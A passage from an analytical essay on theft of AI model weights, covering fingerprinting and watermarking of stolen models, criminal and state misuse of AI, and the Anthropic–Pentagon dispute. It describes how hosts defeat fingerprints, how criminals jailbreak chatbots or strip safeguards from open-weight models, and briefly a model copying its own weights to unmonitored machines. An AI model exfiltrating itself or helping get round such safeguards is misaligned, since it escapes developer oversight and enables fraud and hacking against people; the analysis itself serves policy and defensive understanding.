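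The absence of matching queries in the developer's logs would be only a weak clue to theft, because the attackers might have used an open-weight model or been very capable themselves. The developer could check whether its own model can reproduce the attack and whether freely available ones fail. Even a clear result would show only that a model of about that quality was involved, and a rival developer might have one.

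### Fingerprints

A more direct approach is model fingerprinting, which identifies a model, or one derived from it, by something distinctive in its weights or behaviour. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes one common form, in which the developer trains a secret question and answer into the weights. Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* suggests a similar method, in which a passphrase triggers a hidden behaviour. If a state put a stolen model on a public website, the developer could enter the phrase and check for that behaviour.

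In two cases in 2024, people recognised a copied model that anyone could try. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) mention one of them, Llama3-V, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* Its makers hadn't credited the model they built it on, and they eventually withdrew it after outsiders compared the two models' answers. The other was miqu-1-70b, which an anonymous user posted on Hugging Face. It turned out to be a private model that its developer had shared with early customers.

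A developer that planted no identifying mark in its model can look for natural quirks instead. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) construct about 300 unusual prompts, each of which leaves the original model almost evenly split between two words, with a slight preference for one. An unrelated model would share these preferences only by chance, but a modified copy usually keeps most of them. The developer sends each prompt to the suspect model 100 times and counts how often each word appears. The researchers ran these 30,000 queries in about 28 minutes.

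In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) need only 200 answers. They ask both models the same programming questions, then ask again with a few neighbouring letters swapped. If the typos change the two models' answers in similar ways, the models are probably related. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely the developer's own model would have been to write each successive word of the suspect's answers. They do the same with several unrelated models and see which model fits best.

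| Test | Derived models caught | Innocent models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 40% | 1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 54–100%, depending on the original model | 3% |
| Hu and colleagues | 81–98%, depending on the original model and how it was altered | 0–1.5% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable, because each team used its own collection of models and its own limit on false alarms. Han and colleagues' benchmark looks particularly hard, since even a method that could inspect the weights caught only 63% there at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Hu and colleagues' innocent models all came from four other families, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

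Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms in a general search. If a developer tested 1,000 public chatbots, one of which ran on its stolen weights, Han and colleagues' method would wrongly flag about ten services and would probably miss the one using the stolen weights. These tests are much more useful for checking a service the developer already suspects than for finding suspects.

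Most of the modifications in these experiments were also ordinary ones, made by people who weren't trying to hide anything. Nasery and colleagues tested what a host could do to avoid detection. They defeated eight of ten fingerprinting schemes completely and the other two most of the time, while keeping the model useful. Hu and colleagues' method wasn't among the ten. In their own tests, it held up well against a host who knew the general technique, but not against one who had the secret prompts.

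A developer that alleges theft also has to convince other people. *iSeal* (2025) points out that anyone with access to a model can work out its natural quirks and then claim to own it, but only the real developer could have planted a secret during training. The developer could ask a court to order the suspect to hand over its weights, but a dishonest accuser could use such a lawsuit to steal them.

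### When nobody can question the copy

All of these tests require someone to put questions to the suspect model. If the copy runs on a closed network, only the people who stole it can type in Banerjee's passphrase. The developer can't run the tests, and without other evidence it has no reason to suspect that a copy exists.

The developer may still see text that the copy wrote, such as propaganda or phishing emails. Ordinary watermarks don't help here, because the provider's software adds them by nudging the choice of words as the model writes, and a thief can run the model without that software. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, instead put the nudge into the weights. Their method suits mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They train three of these experts to favour words from a secret list. To test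 a suspicious text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model, sees where those three experts are active, and checks whether listed words follow more often than expected.

Given 300 tokens, or about 225 words, this method caught 92.5% of marked texts on average, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Given 100 tokens, roughly the length of a short email, it caught about half. In tests on two models, it still caught 60–65% after further training and 35–57% after another model had paraphrased the text. The mark reduced the models' accuracy only slightly, but a developer has to add it before the theft.

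*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing text to a model. The only preparation it requires is a record of the training order. A model memorizes data from late in training slightly better than data from early on, so the order leaves a faint trace in the text it generates. Detecting that trace takes several hundred thousand tokens, but a few hundred can be enough if the developer repeats the last part of the training run several times, with the data in a different order each time, and compares the results. Repeating 1% of a $78 million run, RAND's figure for GPT-4, would cost about $780,000 each time. A company might pay that to settle a serious suspicion, but not to check every phishing email. The researchers tested the method on small open models, so nobody knows how well it would work on a frontier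 model.

These methods could expose somewho uses a stolen model to write for the public. They don't work when the model is used only to read, for example to summarise ten thousand intercepted messages for an analyst, because outsiders have no text to test.

### What a developer can do about a theft

A developer that learns of a theft still has its own copy of the model and knows it better than the thief does, so it can tell likely targets what the model is good at. If the model is good at finding flaws in a certain kind of software, the companies that maintain that software can start looking for those flaws at once.

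It can also give those companies the same model, so that they can search their own systems for the flaws the thief might find. They won't find exactly the same flaws, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Fixing a flaw also takes longer than finding it. But the thief now has to hurry, because defenders will fix some of the flaws it was saving for later.

To match the thief's capability, defenders also need a model that won't refuse their requests. LaPorte's *Your Incident Response Plan Has a Dependency You Never Approved* describes this imbalance at Hugging Face, where commercial models refused to help the defenders while the attacker was "operating under no usage policy at all". After a theft, the developer would need a quick way to lift such refusals for people it had vetted. Some defenders would misuse that access or lose control of it, but the thief already has the model without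 the refusals, so strict limits on everyone else protect less than they did before the theft.

Finally, the developer can give investigators the details needed to identify the file, the secret phrases or word lists, and a description of the hardware the model needs. It can also tell other AI companies how the thief got in. If the investigation depends on surprise, the developer may prefer to tell only a few people at first, but then most of the likely targets get no warning.

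The law may not require a developer to tell anyone that its weights were stolen. California's 2025 law on frontier models, as passed, makes companies report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The rules can be unclear for other incidents. LawAI, a legal research group, found it far from clear that July's break-in at Hugging Face met every part of a definition covering models that deceive their own developer.

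All of these responses depend on someone discovering the theft. Until then, the targets don't know they need to hurry, and defenders may be working with a weaker model than the attacker's. The same stolen file is therefore worth more to the thief while the theft remains undiscovered.

### Banerjee's reasons for and against

Secrecy also rules out some of the obvious ways to make money from stolen weights. Banerjee doubts that selling public access would be profitable even if secrecy didn't matter. A state such as Russia lacks OpenAI's chips and economies of scale, so it couldn't match OpenAI's prices. It might do better selling access to an excellent model that OpenAI hadn't released, but OpenAI could then release the model and undercut the thief.

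This argument assumes that the thief and the developer are selling to the same customers. The trade in resold Claude access shows demand in places Anthropic won't serve, where it can't undercut anyone directly. But some of those resellers use other people's credentials and pay nothing for computing, so a thief with a data centre to run would struggle to beat their prices. The thief would also be giving the developer a public service to test.

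Selling the weights to another government looks more promising. Banerjee thinks a buyer might pay $100 million or more, though he wrote the post quickly and offers this as a guess. He also gives reasons to doubt it: open-weight models may be only a few months behind, the buyer would have the same trouble making money from public access, and it would learn little from the weights about how to build the next model. But if the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, he says, a thief might get research secrets out of it just by asking. A buyer would also have to trust the seller not to have sold the same file to somebody else.

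Someone might also steal a model to publish it. Banerjee can imagine activists doing this on principle, but thinks a state probably wouldn't, because admitting to the theft would hurt its diplomatic relations. He also includes the possibility that a model steals its own weights by copying them to machines that nobody monitors.

The two remaining motives both involve private use. One is to misuse a model without safeguards, and Banerjee's examples include mass surveillance and weapons development. The other is to get a model before its release. He imagines a future model that makes AI research five times faster and that OpenAI uses only internally. A country that was behind could steal it to catch up. The model's work would also be harder to recognise, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI would have seen what it could do.

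Banerjee adds that a thief may get only one chance, because AI companies would tighten their security after a theft, although he wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances. Companies tighten security only after thefts they know about, so an undetected thief may be able to steal the next model by the same route. This matters because the first stolen model becomes outdated.

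## What unobserved use is worth to criminals

Most criminals would gain little by hiding their use of a model from its provider. A typical fraud pays within days or weeks, so the people running it don't need access to the same model next year. They can replace a banned account cheaply, which makes bans a running cost. Much of what they want from a model, such as translation, sales messages and bookkeeping, is work that honest businesses want too.

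Criminals also have long practice at evading bans. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums up to July 2026. They found an active trade in chatbot accounts, and the same requests for help evading bans that earlier users had made about social media.

### "Date Bait"

An operation that OpenAI named "Date Bait" used a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer to defraud Indonesian men. Workers in the operation gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. The operation very likely ran from Cambodia.

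The scammers had ChatGPT write advertisements for an escort and dating service called Klub Romantis, and paid to show them on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT, along with automated replies generated through the API, kept the conversation going and steered him to fake dating sites, where invented clients won prizes for completing "missions".

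A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the man to complete missions of his own, such as paying for a VIP card or a hotel deposit, each more expensive than the last. The scammers called the final payment the "kill" and justified it with an invented fee. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to fix a data-processing error that had never happened. OpenAI gave this as $12,000, but at early 2026 exchange rates it was closer to $1,200. Once a victim had paid all he could, the scammers blocked him and marked the case as closed.

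The scammers also used ChatGPT to run their office. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analysed the accounts, and produced daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill" value. Based on what the scammers typed, OpenAI thought they might be handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't verify either figure.

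People who seriously feared the query log wouldn't have entered details of their victims and expected takings every day. The supervisors may have thought a ban was the worst that could happen, or may never have considered the risk. Some workers may have had little reason to protect the business. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network whose users kept records of employees' debts and fines and discussed apparent escape attempts, which suggests that some of the staff had been trafficked. Other scammers may well be more cautious.

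OpenAI didn't report what happened to Date Bait after the ban. The scammers probably lost any reports they hadn't saved elsewhere, and couldn't use their automated receptionist until they connected it to another model. But they talked to victims on Telegram and collected the money through banks and digital wallets, none of which OpenAI controls. Replacing twenty accounts at $40 each would cost them $800, which is less than they took in a day if OpenAI interpreted the messages correctly.

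A stolen copy would have kept the paperwork private but wouldn't have hidden the scam from its targets or from the companies that carried the messages. OpenAI began investigating the second Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the apps the scammers used to reach people.

Bans have not ended this kind of fraud. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) reported a ban on an apparently Cambodian group in February, and OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) added networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria in October. These may all have been different people. After the ban it announced in July 2026, OpenAI said it had also made it harder for the network to return.

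Such groups are hard to stop by refusing their requests. Another Cambodian operation posed as law firms that could recover money for people who had lost it to fraud. OpenAI found that the operation used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from victims. A filter can't block that kind of translation without also blocking many honest customers.

### What stolen access costs

A criminal who can't or won't open a new account can buy access from someone else. The prices below come from Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* and from *Free tokens for sale* by Okta, a company that sells login security.

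| What the seller offered | Price |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions and token packages on the grey market | 10–30% of the official subscription price |
| Claude models through one reseller | 5–15% of the official price per token |
| Hijacked access to more than 30 AI providers | 40–60% of the official price |
| A new account with an AI video service | $40 |

The $40 offer was a scam by a seller whom a criminal forum had already banned for cheating customers. Hughes and colleagues also noticed more fake offers of Claude access in 2026. Because some buyers pay and get nothing, the true price of a working account is somewhat higher than advertised.

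Prices can be low because someone else often pays for the computing. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for use he hadn't authorised. In one case Unit 42 handled, thieves were using stolen credentials in a resale service within minutes.

Stolen access to AI services is in plentiful supply. Okta examined a free sample of data from 5,871 infected computers, which a seller released in August 2026 to attract customers. The data contained 561 Anthropic session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and 164 of them hadn't expired. It also held 24 working API keys for other AI services. An unexpired token doesn't always work, since the owner's company may have noticed the theft and locked the account.

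A stolen account also gives a criminal some of the concealment that a stolen copy of the model would, because queries are logged under the victim's account. Kirk warns that this makes crimes much harder to trace. A criminal who goes through a reseller is less well hidden, because the reseller may keep a log too.

### Models that anyone can download

Criminals can avoid providers altogether by running an open-weight model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face that lacked proper safeguards. Some had never had any, and people had removed them from others by further training or by editing the weights, which needs less compute. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed that none had working safeguards.

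Twenty-five of these models had more than a million downloads each, but download counts are weak evidence of criminal use. The most popular, with over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to build their own. On three underground forums, the same researchers found only 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking.

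Many forum users evidently prefer a better model, even if their queries are logged, to a weaker one they can use unobserved. Hughes and colleagues report that working jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots became hard to find after late 2024 and usually lasted a week at most. Some users turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but these were generally slower, much weaker and expensive to run. The supposed developers of one well-known criminal chatbot admitted that it was just an old open-weight model without restrictions, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better. From January 2026, forum users took up Claude in large numbers, mostly for ordinary programming.

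Downloading a model from a stranger carries its own risks. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five "uncensored" models that someone had rigged to infect users' computers. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by late November.

This is also the strongest reason for a criminal to want stolen frontier weights, which would combine a permanent jailbreak with a strong model. But few people on these forums could run such a model. Hughes and colleagues describe many schemes that earn a few hundred dollars a week, which wouldn't cover the cost of the hardware. However, their evidence comes from forums that anyone can join, and could easily miss better-organised groups.

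### Ransomware groups

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. Many ransomware groups now also steal the files and threaten to publish them. A skilled ransomware group has more to fear from a query log than a romance scammer does, and it has more use for help that safeguards block.

Members of a ransomware group may keep the same habits and tools for years. Silent Push's *What Recent Reporting Gets Right About The Gentlemen RaaS* describes how the company followed one attacker for three years through four ransomware groups, partly by an identifying mark in the attacker's copy of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network security. If a provider's log tied a real name to any one of those attacks, investigators could connect that person to the rest, even if the person had since opened a new account.

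*Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group's Rise* (Paganini, 2026) reports that The Gentlemen, the last of the four groups, had listed 483 victims by June 2026. The group has nine core members, and affiliates carry out attacks in exchange for most of the ransom. Internal chats leaked in May showed which models the group liked. Check Point, a security company, reports that the administrator built the group's control panel in three days with AI help, and that the group used DeepSeek and Qwen. KELA (2026) found that one member had shared a version of Qwen3.5 with its refusals removed. This group, at least, found open-weight models good enough for a lot of its programming.

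Other groups risk using a commercial service. IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) reports that the operators of Aurora ransomware used the coding tool Cursor in attacks on seven companies, after getting past its restrictions by claiming the work was a test. They got the help they wanted without stealing a model, but the company behind Cursor could have recorded it.

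Privacy matters more when the group sorts through stolen files. According to the Russian security company Positive Technologies, cited by Самусенко in *ИИ-вымогатели* (2026), extortion groups are moving from outside AI services to their own tools, which lowers the risk of blocks and leaks. A group called TITAN says its system finds the most embarrassing documents and signs of tax evasion, then works out the largest ransom the victim can pay. The system supposedly runs on the group's own machines and processes 700 gigabytes in under an hour. Even if only a hundredth of that were text, a language model would have to read almost half a million tokens a second. TITAN may use simpler software for most of the sorting, or it may be exaggerating to frighten victims. Either way, sorting documents doesn't require a frontier model.

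Running a private model doesn't help much if the group can't protect its own servers. The Gentlemen's chats leaked after a breach probably connected to its hosting company. In October, Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reported that AI chats and stolen credentials had been found on seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two groups. Ransomware groups would presumably keep a stolen model on similar servers.

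An open-weight model or a stolen account therefore seems to be enough for most of what these groups do now. The clearest exception would be finding new software flaws, a task at which the strongest models may be well ahead and may also have their strictest safeguards. But The Gentlemen got into victims' networks almost entirely with stolen passwords and other credentials, and a group with a cheap supply of those has less need to find new flaws itself.

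This could change as AI takes over more of the attack. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an AI agent that hit a technical obstacle during an attack and tried six scripts in under five and a half minutes before finding a way past it. A gang that depends on such an agent loses more when a provider cuts it off than one that uses a chatbot to write emails. The gang can reduce this risk by keeping spare accounts or a weaker open-weight model ready.

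Some researchers expect criminal demand to grow, but they do not predict thefts of frontier weights. Kirk thinks the incentive to steal access will rise as models become more capable and expensive. Positive Technologies, which recommends its own products as a defence, expects more groups to analyse stolen data with AI. Criminals would have a stronger reason to want the weights themselves if safeguards kept improving and open-weight models fell further behind at hacking. They would still need someone able to steal the file, and enough computing power to run it without attracting attention.

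### Holding weights to ransom or selling them

A thief could also make money from weights without running the model, for example by threatening the developer with publication. This wouldn't work with an open-weight model, whose weights are already public, or with a stolen account, which doesn't contain the weights. But the thief has to reveal the theft to make the demand, so the developer then knows the weights were stolen. The developer also can't check that the thief has deleted every copy, which makes paying less attractive.

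Criminals can extort money over a model without stealing it. JadePuffer's ransomware encrypts model files in place, and the security company Sysdig found no function in it for copying them out. Sysdig estimated that redoing the lost training would cost $75,000 to $500,000 per model, which gives some idea of what a victim without recent backups might pay. Extortion of this kind is much easier than moving terabytes out of a frontier developer's network unnoticed.

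Selling to a state could pay far more, if Banerjee's guess of $100 million or more is even roughly right. No theft of a frontier model has been publicly confirmed, so there is no real sale to compare that figure with. The seller would have to find a buyer, prove that the file was genuine without handing it over, and avoid being arrested or robbed by a government. A stolen API key is worth far less, but it sells quickly to strangers who don't ask for proof. The Fireworks intruders, too, were reportedly after access tokens rather than weights.

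A thief who finds a state buyer benefits from secrecy even without using the model, because a buyer planning to use the weights covertly would pay less, or nothing, once the developer knew about the theft.

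## What unobserved use is worth to intelligence services

An intelligence service has more to lose from a query log than most criminals do, because its operations can last for years and a single discovery may ruin several of them.

### Slow work and revealing questions

In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan, a tool that searches networks for weak points, and QTRouter, which hides the source of hackers' traffic by relaying it. A contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY built both tools. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the group operated from May 2018 to June 2026, working for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army.

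Small risks add up over eight years. Suppose each month of API use carries a 2% chance that the provider works out what the user is doing. A six-week fraud would escape notice 97% of the time, but an operation as long as QTFY's (97 months) would do so only 14% of the time. The real risk varies more from month to month, because a careful user may send nothing revealing for years and then paste in one document that exposes the operation, but a longer operation still has more chances for that to happen.

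The questions can also reveal an operation. An officer who plans to recruit a foreign official might ask how to approach someone with that official's job, debts and political views. Even without the name, very few people will fit the description. Someone who wants help exploiting a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about has to show the model the relevant code, and that query may contain the whole secret. If the provider reports the flaw to the maker, an update could fix it for everyone.

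A provider that detects hackers using its model can also discover victims it wasn't looking for. In September 2025 Anthropic detected Chinese state-backed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's account, it spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities. The hackers could replace the banned accounts, but their target list was no longer secret.

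Permanent access matters partly because an agency can't choose when it will need a model. An agency following a coup or a troop movement can't wait out a three-week suspension the way a fraudster can, and a foreign government is most likely to cut off the agency's access during a crisis.

Intelligence agencies don't need unobserved use for all their work. An ordinary account under a false name would be enough when analysts read foreign newspapers or summarise public speeches.

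### Crypto AG

Governments have trusted foreign suppliers with their secrets before, and some have had those secrets read. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries over several decades. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company. Crypto AG sold many customers machines with weakened encryption so that American and German codebreakers could read their messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

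The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the story in February 2020, based largely on an internal CIA history. According to that history, 80 to 90% of Iran's messages were readable during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. The United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's messages during the Falklands war of 1982. Some customers had chosen the company because Switzerland was neutral, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who owned the company and that it exported weak machines.

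Governments that bought Crypto AG's encryption machines also had warnings. In 1986 President Reagan revealed that the United States had intercepted Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman and held him for nine months. Many governments kept buying the machines. Jason Dymydiuk's *RUBICON and revelation* (*Intelligence and National Security*, 2020) is about how the operation survived so much publicity. One reason may be that a government that distrusts its supplier still needs encryption machines and may not know of a better place to buy them.

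The Crypto AG case suggests that an intelligence service shouldn't send its questions to a company that a rival government can influence, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. Crypto AG deceived its customers, whereas AI providers publish their retention rules. Crypto AG's customers also already had what a thief of model weights wants, a system in their own hands that the supplier couldn't switch off. Having the machines in their own embassies didn't protect them, because the company had built in the weakness before delivery.

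The Crypto AG affair is therefore more relevant to licensed copies and open-weight models than to API access. A developer is unlikely to have sabotaged the file it uses to serve its own customers, so stolen weights are probably sound. But a developer that expected a theft could leave a doctored copy where a thief would find it. Crypto AG's owners also needed to intercept the messages, which travelled by radio or cable. A model on a closed network sends nothing out, so a hidden fault couldn't easily reveal users' questions to outsiders, though it could still produce bad answers.

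### Undisclosed software flaws

Intelligence services also keep secrets that lose most of their value when somebody else learns them. A zero-day, for example, is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so has had no time to fix. An agency that finds one can use it to break into computers for as long as it stays secret.

In 2017, RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimated how long zero-day flaws stay undisclosed. A private research group let them examine more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between the group's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. For a quarter of the flaws, the gap was less than about a year and a half, and for another quarter it was more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year.

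Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a higher figure in *Taking Stock* (2017), where they estimated that someone else independently discovers 15 to 20% of flaws within a year. Their data came from public records of flaws in browsers and other widely used software, where many people are looking, while RAND's came from a private collection. For an agency that depends on ten flaws at once, the chance of losing at least one in a year is 44% at RAND's rate and 80 to 89% at the higher estimates.

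Either way, most flaws survive the year if nobody reveals them, so a single question to an AI provider can add significantly to an agency's risk of losing one. If there is a 6% chance that the provider will notice the flaw and tell the software's maker, asking once adds about as much risk as an ordinary year does at RAND's rate.

Stolen weights lose their value faster than the software flaws in a stockpile. A flaw can stay useful for as long as people run the affected software. A model as old today as the average flaw in RAND's study would date from about January 2020, when OpenAI's best public language model was GPT-2. That model had trouble keeping to a subject for a page, and its weights would not be worth guarding now.

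A stolen copy of the weights also keeps working just as well after the developer learns of the theft, whereas a software flaw stops working on updated machines once the program's maker fixes it. Someone else can find the same flaw by looking carefully but can't rediscover the same weights that way, though a rival can build an equally good model.

RAND's numbers also predate AI systems that search code for flaws. The rate of rediscovery has probably risen since then, especially for flaws found with a stolen copy of a model that defenders also use.

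### The Pentagon and Claude

The most detailed public evidence of how a government thinks about depending on an AI supplier comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US military. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms, some of them on classified networks. Anthropic's terms for this work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

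In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The label lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Besides the risk of a cut-off, these concerns resemble the risk Crypto AG's customers faced when they relied on encryption machines that had been secretly weakened.

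Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, denied that the company could reach, change or switch off Claude once the model runs on a classified network, or see what the military does with it. The company said it had no remote "kill switch" and argued that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly instead of arguing about it in public.

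Anthropic had good reason to say this, but the government had strong reason to disprove it and didn't. Evidence in a parallel case in California describes the arrangement. Anthropic hands the model to the department or its main contractor and has no further role in the deployment. It can't update the model like ordinary software. Any change means training a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons exists only in the contract.

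Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this evidence. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) noted that the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access, and held that the designation before the court was unlawful retaliation against a critic.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September in a case about a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a broader law. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, had called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic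 shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Anthropic's control of Claude | None once the model is in place | Continues through each new version |

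Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The second designation stands in the meantime, and the court hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

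The two courts don't really disagree on the technical question. An isolated deployment protects a customer from an immediate cut-off, but the customer still needs the supplier when the model becomes outdated. A stolen model also becomes outdated, and the thief can't order the next version.

The case also shows that a supplier can learn about how its model is used without seeing any prompts. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive told the department that he had no objection to the use. Anthropic's information presumably came from people, because the company couldn't read Claude's logs.

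Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had proposed that the department could telephone for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. The supplier would learn from such a call that something unusual was about to happen. Few intelligence services would agree to make one, even to a company in their own country.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of the problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this, but a hostile intelligence service could not realistically ask Anthropic for the same help.

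An American agency that wants a private copy of a strong model can therefore buy one, at least if it has a good relationship with the supplier. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that OpenAI agreed to supply the military after the Pentagon cancelled its $200 million contract with Anthropic. China's agencies can't buy isolated copies of Claude or GPT, which gives them a reason for theft that the Pentagon doesn't have.

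### Europe after the suspension

America's allies are somewhere in between. They can buy access to American models, but the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that Washington could take it away overnight. Many Europeans concluded that the US government had a "kill switch" for their AI and might one day use it to pressure them.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks these fears were overblown. He describes the suspension as the administration's hasty reaction to a reported jailbreak, when export controls were its only tool for responding. He argues that if Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without ordering some of its most profitable companies to turn away customers.

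He is probably right about the motive. The order also cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees, which would make little sense if the aim were to threaten Brussels. But the order still worked as a kill switch, and an intelligence service has to plan for what a supplier's government can do. The motive makes little difference to an analyst who loses a model for nearly three weeks. If export controls were the only tool available in June, the next hasty reaction may have the same result.

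Reiners himself gives Europeans some reasons to keep worrying. When the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June, it received informal guarantees that it wouldn't have to copy American export controls on chips. The EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, mainly wanted guarantees of access to American chips and models, but got none. The G7 countries discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but Reiners says American controls on frontier models have only tightened since. He proposes that Washington guarantee access.

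A guarantee would help businesses more than intelligence services, because it would make a cut-off less likely but wouldn't stop an American provider from keeping logs or an American court from ordering their disclosure. Running an open-weight model on European machines avoids both cut-offs and American logs, and Reiners expects Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi to be hard to resist. European agencies would then have to worry about what a Chinese developer might have trained into the weights, a risk closer to the Crypto AG problem.

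### Chinese hackers and DeepSeek

China's state-linked hackers have been using open-weight models for some time, apparently with good results. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found such groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used, but said DeepSeek's were popular.

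A fuller copy of the story, NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, names three of the groups. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits. Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek. Teleboyi used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

The doubling is hard to interpret because the published story doesn't give the number of attacks or TeamT5's comparison period. The groups may also have grown or received new orders. Taiwan's own count of intrusion attempts against government networks, which Lee cites, rose by only about 10%, from 2.4 million a day in 2024 to 2.63 million in 2025. That count includes a lot of automated probing and covers a different period, so it doesn't contradict TeamT5's finding but gives it little support.

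TeamT5's explanation for DeepSeek's popularity has little to do with secrecy. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said the model was "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", while Western models were highly sought-after but took more effort to get around. TeamT5 hadn't recorded any incidents involving Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. If so, these groups couldn't afford to run a stolen frontier model either, unless their government gave them the computers.

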